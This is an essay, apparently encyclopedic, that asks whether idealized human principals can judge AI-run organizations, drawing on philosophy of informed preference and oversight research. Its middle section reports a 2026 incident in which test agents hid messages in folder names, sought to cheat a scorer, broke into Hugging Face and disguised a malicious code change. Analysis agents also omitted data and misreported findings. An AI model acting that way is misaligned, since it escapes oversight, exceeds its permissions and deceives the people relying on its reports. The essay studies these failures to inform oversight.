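# Can human principals be idealized to understand AI organizations that work at superhuman scale?

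## The question and the terms it needs

An idealized principal is an imagined version of a real person or group that has facts, time or mental abilities the original lacks. Philosophers use such figures to define what is right, or what is good for someone. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, use idealized principals to define what a very capable AI system should aim for. The idea also suggests a test for AI-run organizations, meaning firms, agencies or projects in which AI agents do most of the work and make most of the operating decisions. An organization's *principals* are the people or bodies that direct it and on whose behalf it acts. Under this test, the organization still follows human direction if its principals would endorse what it does once fully informed.

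For a small firm this is close to common sense. But an organization of AI agents can do more in a few months than any person could read about or hold in mind, so it is unclear what "fully informed" means. It is also unclear whether a person with enough added capacity to take it all in would still speak for the organization's owners.

### A board and its last quarter

Suppose a board of seven people owns a firm that supplies hospitals, and several thousand AI agents staff it. Over a quarter, the agents negotiate with suppliers, set prices, write the firm's software, answer customers and check one another's work. At the end, the directors read a summary that some of the agents prepared, ask a few questions and approve. Did the agents act as the board wanted?

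Suppose the agents won a discount on syringes by promising the manufacturer to stop buying from its smaller rival. They could explain that to the board in one sentence. Now suppose that tens of thousands of small price changes, each with a sensible reason, added up to charging rural hospitals more than urban ones. No agent decided on that policy or wrote it down. Any justification for it would depend on cost models, contract terms and forecasts that would take months to explain.

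The firm's *record* is whatever the firm stored of what its agents did, wrote and reasoned during the quarter. A *verdict* is a principal's judgment of whether they would endorse a piece of conduct. The board reached a verdict when it approved the quarter, but it based that verdict on a small part of the record, and the directors would have approved any quarter with the same summary. If the summary left out the syringe deal, they approved the deal formally without having judged it.

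Welfare economists face a version of this problem, because they often measure how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) lists the standard objections: actual preferences often rest on inaccurate information, they shift with the framing of the options, and people adapt them to bad circumstances. All three apply to the board's preferences too. The agents who write the summary also frame it, and directors who have heard nothing about supplier contracts for years may stop wanting to hear about them.

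The natural fix is to ask what the board *would* approve if it knew more. Everyday cases make this look obviously right. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) describes a thirsty man who no longer wants the drink in front of him once he learns that it is poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defense attorney. In both cases, the new information seems to have improved the desire. The syringe deal is similar. If the directors were told about it, whatever they then thought of it would count for more than the approval they gave in ignorance.

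An *idealization* is a specified, imagined change to a real person (more facts, time, memory or intelligence), made so that their verdict can serve as a standard. *Full information* is the knowledge the idealized principal is supposed to have, though the phrase covers several different things. How far the change goes matters. Fumagalli distinguishes the preferences people happen to have, the informed preferences they can form from accurate information and considered judgment, and the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends informed preferences as a basis for judging welfare, thinks ideal preferences are untenable, and allows the amount of information a person needs to vary with the choice. Informed preferences are enough for the syringe deal, but the rural prices may require something closer to ideal preferences.

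### A short history of idealized approval

Adam Smith proposed an early version of the idea in the eighteenth century, holding that people judge conduct properly when they see it as a well-informed and impartial spectator would. Roderick Firth gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1952, as an account of what moral words mean. On his account, to call an act wrong is to claim that any "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all, and Firth accepted that any plausible description of it would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that this cuts the observer off from human sensibilities, so that nobody can tell how it would react or why its reactions should bind anyone. The board faces a further difficulty because Firth's observer is no one in particular.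 Its reaction might settle whether the rural prices were *right*, but the directors are asking whether the prices were what *they* wanted.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), idealized a particular person to determine which of that person's desires are rational. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Rosati (1995) points out that Brandt required only *available* information, which is a little less than full information, though she regards the further step as a natural response to fairly obvious objections. Brandt's restriction would still leave the board with almost as much to take in, because everything in a stored record is available.

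Peter Railton, in his 1986 article *Moral Realism*, took the further step in order to say what is good for a person in terms of natural facts. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person A who has "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and complete knowledge of A's constitution, history and circumstances. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

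Railton asks A+ about A's situation rather than A+'s own because A may badly need more information, while A+ already has all of it. Similarly, an idealized board would have no use for a better quarterly summary but might still want the actual board to demand one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought idealization into AI alignment as a way to specify what a superintelligent AI should do on humanity's behalf. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI act on humankind's "wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and only where different people's wishes, extended in this way, agree.

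Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, tried to turn the same thought into a mathematical definition. Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*. The designer gives the AI a description of a process that would arrive at a good goal, instead of stating the goal. According to the essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, Christiano's version starts from a mathematical model of a single human brain and an environment specified for it. The imagined person reflects there for as long as they need, with unlimited computing power, and the AI's goal depends on the result. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

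A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a post about the same proposal, pointed out that the AI only has to reason well about what the imagined process would probably produce, not run it. Likewise, nobody has to build an idealized board if someone has good grounds for predicting its verdict. The directors want to use the idealized board to judge conduct that has already happened, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted a goal to give an AI in advance.

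### What an idealized verdict must satisfy

The *comprehension requirement* is that the idealized principal understands the conduct being judged. This requirement matters, even though it may look obvious, for a reason that emerges from a dispute over why anyone should idealize at all.

David Enoch pressed that question in 2005 with an analogy to a watch. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading on the watch *made* it that time, there would be nothing to improve. So if the board's wanting something makes it the right thing for the firm to do, why improve the board? Sobel replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information and experience give a person a more accurate understanding of what an option would really be like. He compares this to an ice cream tasting in which the taster cleanses the palate between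 flavors, a step that makes sense even if nobody running the tasting has a prior view about which flavor should win.

If Sobel is right, the whole purpose of idealization is understanding. A director who has the entire record on a drive, or even in memory, but cannot follow what the pricing agents were doing is no better placed to judge the rural prices than she was before. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati, includes understanding in the definition of such theories, on which a person's good is roughly what she would want if she "fully comprehended, both intellectually and imaginatively" her situation and the lives open to her.

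The *tracking requirement* is that any difference between the idealized principal's verdict and the actual person's must come from better information, not from caring about different things. Railton warns in a footnote that giving someone the information and capacities his definition calls for may disturb their psychology and so change what the idealization was meant to measure. He concludes that the subject needs a "perturbation theory", though he does not think the problem alone justifies skepticism.

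In Christiano's proposal, the setup itself could change a person's values in ways unrelated to their original ignorance. One critic worried that a person shut in a box for years to answer a moral question would grow resentful and might answer wrongly out of spite. The reply was that someone with unlimited computing power could create pleasant surroundings and company, but that their values might shift in other ways. Someone surrounded by apparently infinitely powerful computers would work out that their situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

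This doubt reflects a more general one about why the real directors, or anyone else, should defer to an idealized director who never sat on the board. Murphy (1999) compares the general doubt to an old complaint about social contract theory, that a bargain struck by imaginary people does not bind actual ones. The tracking requirement is meant to give them a reason to defer, which is that the idealized director wants what they want and knows more about how to get it.

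It can be hard to tell whether a change of mind passes the requirement, even in small cases. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) imagines David, who feels nothing for music now but would become a fan if he were fully informed. Zhuang finds it counter-intuitive to conclude that a music festival is good for David as he is. Sobel reaches the opposite judgment about a similar case, in which a person who has no desire for pineapple, but would love it on tasting it, may well benefit from eating some. The same difficulty arises if a director who objects to the rural prices spends a year studying the economics of rural supply and no longer minds them. She may have changed her mind because she learned something, or because she spent the year among people who think about hospitals as cost curves and picked up their way of thinking.

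### The dilemma

Yudkowsky already had a measure of the strain between the two requirements. He defined *distance* as how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. At short distance, they would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At medium distance, they would first need extended education and argument. At long distance, they would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible". The case of Fred and the diamond is one of short distance. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want in an AI's code. This Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer, and Yudkowsky wonders whether Fred as he is today would recognize the man he had become.

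He advised that people acting for others should usually rely only on short-distance extrapolation, and should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Even for an AI, he thought, distance should weaken a "do this" from the extrapolated self much faster than a "don't". The syringe deal is at short distance from the board. The rural prices are at medium distance at best, and a verdict on the whole quarter could be even further away.

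With the two requirements in hand, the problem takes this form:

1. A mild idealization, such as the same seven directors with more facts and a few more weeks, leaves them unable to understand conduct on the scale of an AI-run organization.
2. A strong idealization, one that gives them enough memory and intelligence to understand it, produces someone whose verdict may not be theirs.
3. There may be no degree of idealization that meets both requirements.

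If there is none, "what the board would endorse if fully informed" does not identify any verdict that could serve as a standard for the firm.

Premise 3 does not follow from the other two. Let *c* be the least idealization at which the directors understand the conduct, and *t* the greatest at which the verdict is still theirs. A usable standard exists only if *c* ≤ *t*. Premises 1 and 2 are the claims that *c* is high and that *t* has a limit, and both could be true with *c* well below *t*. The value of *c* rises as the organization does more, and is close to zero for a corner shop, while *t* seems to depend mainly on the people. So the dilemma, if it is real, arises only once an organization reaches some size, and it is no objection to idealized approval in general. Treating idealization as a single quantity is a simplification, since ten more years of reading might change a director much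 less than a tenfold memory would, or much more.

Premise 1 depends partly on quantities, so the next section compares the output of an AI-run organization with what a person can read and remember. Premise 1 also depends on what "fully informed" can mean for someone of limited capacity, and the section after that covers philosophers' objections to full information. Premise 2 depends on whether an enhanced person keeps the original's authority, which is the subject of an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and of the section following those two.

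Premise 3 can be challenged in several ways. Many ordinary people might understand together what none of them could understand alone, as in HCH, an imagined tree of people who pass parts of a question to one another. The comprehension requirement might also be too strict, if a judge can reach a correct verdict on conduct they do not understand. Each objection has its own section, as does the option of leaving the directors as they are and lowering *c* by keeping the firm within what they can follow.

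## How much an AI organization does and how little a person can take in

According to Premise 1 of the dilemma, the seven directors could not understand what their firm did in a quarter even with more facts and a few more weeks. This might be true for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different change to the directors.

One problem is volume. The agents may produce more letters, code and reasoning than seven people could read in their lifetimes, even if every page is easy. If this were the only problem, a director would need only more time or a faster reading speed.

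Joint complexity is a different problem. Anyone could find the gap between rural and urban prices by averaging them in a spreadsheet. Deciding whether the gap was justified is harder, because the cost models, contract terms and forecasts behind it depend on one another. A director could read and agree with each of them and still not understand how they fit together. A larger memory would help her more than extra time, because she has to consider them all at once.

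Speed also limits what directors can oversee. The agents might negotiate, sign and carry out a supply contract between two board meetings. The directors may fully understand the contract once they see it, but by then they can't stop it. This gap is the easiest to close in a thought experiment, because we can imagine the firm paused while a director reads. Speed therefore has little effect on an idealized verdict about past conduct, even though it greatly reduces the directors' actual control.

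The director may also lack the concepts she needs to understand what she reads. If the pricing agents relied on a statistical measure of supply risk that nobody on the board knew, she could memorize the page and still not know what it meant until she had learned the concepts behind it, possibly over years. Of the ways to idealize her, learning also seems the most likely to change what she cares about, as with the director who spent a year studying rural supply and stopped minding the prices.

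A record can have one of these problems without the others. A year of warehouse temperature logs is very long but easy to understand, and most readers may be unable to follow a ten-line proof even though they can read it in a minute.

### What one person can read and hold in mind

*How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled earlier studies of reading speed and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, someone reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read about 29 million words. This estimate is generous, because nobody reads for eight hours without a break, and code and technical logs take longer to read than ordinary prose.

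The usual estimate, from Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), is that people can keep about four items in working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are thinking with at the moment. Each item is a "chunk", meaning anything the person already knows as a single unit. A director with thirty years in procurement can treat a standard supply contract as one chunk, while a newcomer has to keep its clauses in mind separately.

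The four-chunk limit applies to how many unfamiliar things a person can compare at once, not to how much they can understand. People follow long proofs and large novels with the help of notes, diagrams and time. The limit matters most when a judgment depends on many new things together and nobody has yet grouped them into larger units.

Overseeing even one AI agent may strain a person's capacity. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what an effective overseer has to do at each decision: judge the step as an expert would, foresee unwanted results, track a plan with many stages, move between scattered sources, and remember the agent's goals, present state and past actions. They also argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Their position paper describes this load carefully, drawing on other people's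 studies, but includes no new measurements. The description is also of overseeing one agent, while the hospital supplier has several thousand.

### Three investigators and 1,200 agents

The best-documented attempt to work out what a large group of AI agents did followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in folder names on a server that OpenAI used to distribute software packages. Many had impossible tasks, and they used the messages to look for ways to cheat the test's automated scorer. Roughly 700 then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

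OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and, at unusual length, the methods they had to use.

Nobody wanted the group of 1,200 agents to exist, so it was not an AI-run organization in the ordinary sense, but the agents did divide up work, share files and hand out assignments. The investigators also had the agents' raw written reasoning, which few firms could offer an outsider. If people struggled to understand this group from that record, a board would probably struggle to understand its own firm.

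The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over three visits, and had seven questions to answer. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each holding one agent's actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. (A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one.)

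A rough calculation shows what that means for a human reader. Assume one million tokens per transcript, which is low, and 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English:

- 1,300 transcripts × 1,000,000 tokens × 0.75 = 975 million words
- 975 million words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 68,000 hours
- 68,000 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year ≈ 34 years

If all three investigators had only read, eight hours a day for six days, they would have covered about 0.2 percent of the transcripts. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the limit on their use of its models to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, AI readers could read all the transcripts in three and a quarter minutes, as fast as about 1.26 million people. If each transcript were five million tokens long, one person would need about 170 years to read them all, and the AI readers would need 16 minutes.

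The assumptions are crude. Transcripts full of code probably contain fewer words per token than prose does, which would make the estimate of human reading time too high, but people also read code much more slowly than 238 words a minute, which makes it too low. The AI figure is a best case because it assumes full use of the limit, and passing a text through a model once doesn't guarantee useful output. Even so, no plausible correction brings the human figure close to six days.

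So Wijk and colleagues handed most of the reading to AI. They spent about $400,000 of free credits on agents built on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents, which often managed layers of further agents, searched the transcripts and picked out a small number of snippets for the investigators to read.

The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of summaries. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages takes 35 hours to read once, which is a large part of six days for anyone who also has other work to do. The investigators ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for a particular kind of behavior, and did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. Two of those three were about how the agents organized large joint projects and teams.

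### What the investigators took on trust

The hospital directors rely on a summary the agents wrote. The investigators were more skilled, more suspicious and better equipped than most boards, and they still say they had to defer to their analysis agents "to a substantial extent".

The investigators report that while they were drafting one figure, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and they did not notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also mistook PHASEONE, a word that kept turning up on the message board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was a name, usually that of an agent directing hundreds of others.

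The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that reported this never plainly called it malicious or deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent was trying to mislead them. A human board could likewise get a slanted summary even if no agent lied to it.

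The investigators also could not rule out that the model doing the analysis had lied to them. It was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for data, because they had no direct access to its systems. For the first two visits, that data included about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the set was missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that they had roughly 30 percent of it. Without the check, they might have kept describing the whole incident from that fraction. OpenAI then provided a much fuller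 set, and the investigators repeated their check and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages.

Despite all this, they write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They also believe that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors their analysis agents made. The two judgments are consistent because the second slightly idealizes the researcher, giving an ordinary person more time and nothing else. Such a person, in their view, would understand the record better than the AI readers did.

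That is some evidence that a mild idealization could deal with volume, but it is weaker than it looks because "enough time" here means at least 34 years. Someone who read for that long would forget most of the early transcripts before reaching the late ones, so they would be limited by memory instead of time.

The investigators did reach firm conclusions on several of the questions a principal would care about most. They established that the agents had cooperated on the attack and had often recognized that it was outside their task. A principal would not need 34 years to judge that a break-in was wrong. Similarly, the board could judge the syringe deal from one sentence, if someone found that sentence and passed it on.

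### Complexity, speed and unfamiliar messages

A group of 1,200 agents contains 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 possible pairs and about 287 million possible groups of three. These numbers are upper limits on the relationships that someone might have to understand. They overstate the difficulty, since most pairs never dealt with each other and 1,200 human employees would form just as many.

How the agents passed work around is a better indication. The agent whose name the investigators had misread sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with that agent. Such projects let the group reach milestones that the investigators believe a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long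 time. A person who read one whole transcript would have learned about part of a project and might never have found out what the project was.

The message board was hard to understand much more because of its joint complexity than its volume. It held about 63,000 messages, excluding files. If they averaged 20 words, one person could have read them all in about 88 hours, or eleven working days. But Wijk and colleagues report that the messages were hard to interpret without knowing what the sender and recipients had been doing, so reading them alone would have achieved little. The investigators could sort the messages by project only after they had a nearly complete set of transcripts for background. Even then they used an AI classifier, which confused two of the main categories so often that the investigators merged them.

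Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 somewhat cryptic notes. At 20 words each, that comes to about 130 words a minute, which a person could have read as they arrived, but nobody was reading them. Agents had gained administrator access to the same server on June 26, and OpenAI opened a security investigation only on July 5, after the agents' heavy use of the server had caused an outage. OpenAI reset the server and restarted its experiments on July 7, and the new message board appeared the next day.

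The attack moved faster. Early on July 11, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset, and by that afternoon the agents could run their own code on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined in. The last significant attack came on July 13, more than two weeks before the outside investigators began work.

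*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Australian government commissioned, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among its concerns. The July timeline only partly fits that description, because people weren't paying attention even before there was too much to follow. Someone watching the board on the first evening could have raised the alarm without understanding much of it.

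One risk in the same framework is that communication between agents drifts beyond what people can read, which would be a gap in concepts. The July record contains hints of this: agents often seemed to understand at once messages that looked far too short to make sense alone. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, and so shared background that no person had. The investigators quote one message containing two phrases they could not interpret.

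This is weak evidence that the agents had ideas people lack. The subject was ordinary computer security, and the obstacles were abbreviations and missing background, which a patient expert can often overcome. If the agents had used concepts the expert lacked, the expert would have remained stuck even after someone spelled out every abbreviation.

A record can also leave things out. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) describes concern among safety researchers that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to do less of its thinking in readable text than earlier models. A director could not recover reasoning that the firm never stored, even with more reading time or a better memory, so this limit applies to an idealized reader as much as to a real one.

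### Staff who no longer read the code

The July agents were cheating on a test, and ordinary, authorized work by AI agents may be easier to follow. AI companies are the obvious place to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects much of the evidence and argues that outside examiners should test whether staff understand the AI-made work they approve.

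Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that by August Claude "led" 26 percent of its research and development work. On the scale Anthropic uses, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could do this supervising, correcting and approving without understanding the work.

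In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code, described a stage of AI adoption at which "hundreds to thousands of agents run", AI starts most of them, and people step in only for exceptions. He placed Anthropic one stage earlier and said it was pushing toward this one.

One Anthropic employee spoke of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that his colleagues were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven research, and that he barely looked at raw code himself. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of Astra read what another had written. He added that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

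These are three people's impressions, and they come from a paper that argues for more checking. The companies' figures have weaknesses too. The companies measured themselves, and the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how well people understand that code, because an engineer could in principle read every line before accepting it.

Bodkin and colleagues tried to test that last possibility on leading open-source AI projects, whose development anyone can inspect. Up to June 2026, new code increased while human review comments per line fell. The rate was far lower still for accounts that ran fleets of agents. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer may read carefully and say nothing. Still, a fall in comments per line would be odd if engineers were keeping up with the extra code.

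The same paper argues that the volume of AI work is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. The July investigation also suggests this. If so, the gaps that matter most today are the ones that time, memory and help with sorting can narrow, and the gap in concepts is mostly a future problem. Premise 1 would then be true at present because the agents do far more than the directors can get through, even though the directors could understand most of it piece by piece.

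### No chief executive reads everything either

One objection is that large human organizations already do more than any one person can take in. The head of a large bank or hospital chain reads a tiny fraction of what the staff write and could not explain most of the firm's software. Shareholders know even less. Yet few people conclude that owners have lost control of such companies merely because the companies are large. If scale alone made idealized approval meaningless, it would have been meaningless for big companies a century ago.

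Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, shows that there is much truth in this. Anton Valukas, a lawyer appointed by the bankruptcy court to investigate, found in his 2010 *Report of the Examiner* that Lehman had used an accounting device known as Repo 105 to move tens of billions of dollars off its balance sheet just before it reported its results, and that its board had not known. The directors had approved accounts that left out something they would badly have wanted to know. Lehman's staff were all human, yet its board was in the same position as the hospital supplier's directors with the syringe deal.

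In a human firm, though, somebody understood each part. No director knew about Repo 105, but the people who carried out the transactions knew what they were for, and Valukas could interview employees. Understanding of the whole firm was spread over thousands of people, and a patient enough investigator could collect it. An AI-run organization may do things that no person has ever understood, and an investigator would then have no human understanding of them to collect.

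This reply has considerable merit, but it overstates how well people understand the human firms they work in. Employees follow procedures whose purpose they never learned, maintain software whose developers left years ago, and forget why they did things. More importantly, people can understand every part of a firm without understanding the whole. A thousand human sales representatives, each with sensible reasons for each price, could overcharge rural hospitals just as the agents did, without any of them knowing that the firm had such a policy. The reply works much better for volume than for joint complexity, because people can divide up reading.

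It may also underrate AI agents as witnesses. Many of the July agents left a written record of their reasoning, which human employees do not. An AI agent can also answer questions at any hour without a lawyer present. Wijk and colleagues were unable to question the model behind most of the attack only because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the incident, and another firm could keep its models available.

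Such an interview may not be worth much, because a new copy of a model that reads an old transcript is in much the same position as any other reader of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reasoning that did not reflect what had driven their actions. Human witnesses mislead people too, but an examiner can check one trader's story with another trader, and more or less understands the incentives and excuses of both. The July investigators had to check the work of one AI agent with another built on the same model, and in the case of the malicious code change, the check made the account worse.

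Besides explaining things to their principals, human employees can object. At Lehman, a senior vice president named Matthew Lee wrote to management in May 2008 with concerns about the accounts, and he later told the auditors about Repo 105. His warnings did not save the bank, but they show that someone inside the firm could recognize a problem that the directors would have cared about. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, and none went through with it. The search relied on AI, and OpenAI had not given these agents the job of protecting anyone's interests. A firm could train its agents to report problems, and some would probably do it better than frightened employees. But the firm could not assume that they would, whereas in a large human staff someone is at least likely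 to speak up.

The comparison with human firms shows that premise 1, as a claim about any single director, is true of every large organization, so it gives no special reason to worry about AI. But an AI-run organization can lose the wider group of people whose partial understanding a director could draw on. In a human firm, a board that wants to judge the rural prices can question the people who set them and try to put the answers together, which is hard but familiar. If nobody has that partial understanding, someone has to acquire it from scratch, and an account of idealized approval has to specify who that is and how much they would need to know.

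## What "fully informed" can mean for a person with limited capacity

Anyone who set out to acquire that missing understanding would need to know when to stop. The obvious answer is "once they are fully informed", but the phrase can mean at least five different things. For a director of the hospital supplier, they are:

- *Every fact:* she knows everything that is true, inside the record and outside it.
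- *Every relevant fact:* she knows everything that bears on her verdict, and nothing else matters.
- *An accurate summary:* she has read a short, true account of the quarter that leaves out nothing important.
- *Vivid acquaintance:* she knows what the agents' conduct was like for the people it affected.
- *True answers:* she can ask anything about the quarter and get a true answer.

A director who knew every fact about the rural prices would know each message and calculation behind them, the finances of every hospital, and what each hospital would have paid if the agents had priced differently, which no record contains. She would have to know far less if "fully informed" meant knowing every *relevant* fact. To judge the syringe deal, for example, she needs to know about the promise to the manufacturer but not the warehouse temperatures. But someone else would have to pick out the relevant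 facts for her, because she can't do that without reading everything.

Boards usually rely on summaries they hope are accurate. Brandt and Railton wanted people to imagine the facts vividly as well as know them. A table showing that rural hospitals paid 9 percent more gives a director little idea of what a rural pharmacist had to do without. She would learn much more from a week in the pharmacy, but she couldn't spend a week with each of the thousands of people affected by the firm's prices.

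True answers to her questions would save her a lot of reading. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one item among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If she suspected that one of a million messages contained an improper promise, she could find it by asking, twenty times, whether it was in the first half of those remaining. But she would only know to ask if she already suspected the promise. The July investigators could have asked early on whether PHASEONE was a name, but they had no reason to.

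### Why nobody could know everything

Knowing every fact may be impossible even for an imaginary director. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that someone who knew everything could not decide what to do. In its final form, his argument has three premises:

1. Someone who is certain what she will do, on grounds other than her own deliberation, cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
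2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
3. Someone who knows everything is certain, on such grounds, about everything she will do.

It follows that no perfectly rational agent knows everything. The "other grounds" could be an agent's complete knowledge of her own brain and the laws that govern it. If she can work out from these that she will sign a contract tomorrow, she has no reason to ask herself whether to sign it. People often know what they will do because they have decided to do it, so Premise 1 excludes knowledge based on deliberation.

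Premise 2 is open to doubt. Railton argues that conscious reasoning is a failsafe for when our unreflective responses go wrong, so someone who never goes wrong doesn't need it. Baker answers that this undermines most versions of the theory. The ideal agent's wants were supposed to carry weight because she had tested them by reflecting on full information, and she can't do that without conscious reasoning.

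The ideal agent might try to ignore what she knows about her own future while she decides, but she would need a standard for choosing which facts to ignore. A teacher grading essays can ignore the students' taste in music because he already knows it has nothing to do with the grade. The ideal agent has no such prior standard if her choice is what *makes* an option right. Baker compares her to an archer, who can sensibly aim off to allow for the wind when the target is fixed, but not when the bull's-eye is defined as the place where a perfectly straight shot would land.

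A defender could also settle for a slightly less than perfect agent. Baker thinks this may be the best way for such theories to develop, but the agent could fall short in several ways. She could know less about her own future, lose the power to deliberate, or deliberate in spite of what she knows. These versions of the agent might give conflicting advice, and Baker knows of no principled way to choose between them.

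Baker's target is the claim that what an ideal agent would choose explains *all* reasons for action. He leaves open whether his argument also defeats narrower theories, such as Railton's account of a person's good, and suggests that their defenders may be entitled to set some facts aside. The board's question is narrower still, because the directors want to judge last quarter, and knowing everything in its record would not make them certain of what they will decide next. The record might include a pricing agent's forecast that the board would approve, but a forecast would not make the directors certain either, and they have good reason to ignore it anyway. So the board can be imagined as knowing every fact in the record without facing Baker's objection, which applies only if the board is imagined as knowing every fact there is.

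### One judge and many lives

In the mid-1990s, Rosati, Sobel and Loeb raised different problems while discussing what makes a whole life good for the person who lives it. One of Loeb's opening examples is a philosopher who considers becoming a lifeguard until he learns that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. To compare the two careers with *full* information, he would also need to know what decades of each would be like for him.

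Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the standpoint he would need a "birds-eye point of view", which takes in the viewpoints he would have in each of his possible lives. She argues that no one could occupy it. Her argument, as Norlin (1995) reports it in his review, comes down to four premises:

1. To compare two lives, an adviser must fully appreciate what each would be like for the person living it.
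2. To appreciate a life fully, she must be a certain sort of person, with the sensibilities that the life involves.
3. Some lives involve sensibilities that exclude one another.
4. An adviser who could take on all these sensibilities would have no settled character of her own, and so no basis for preferring one life to another.

Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't raise this problem, because eating one flavor doesn't change the eater's tastes.

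Norlin replies that this shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that with enough memory one person could appreciate quite different viewpoints. People do this on a small scale when they remember what they cared about before a religious conversion or the birth of a child. But they remember it as the people they have since become, so Rosati could answer that they no longer fully appreciate the earlier life.

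Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is "unworkable". He considers how the idealized person would get her knowledge in the first place:

1. To judge how good a life would be for her, she must know what living it is like.
2. She cannot learn what some experiences are like from a report, so she must have them.
3. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones.
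4. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she makes many separate judgments, and it is unclear from what standpoint she could combine them.

Surprise illustrates a problem with serial experience. Someone who already knows everything that will happen cannot learn what surprise feels like, so she is not fully informed.

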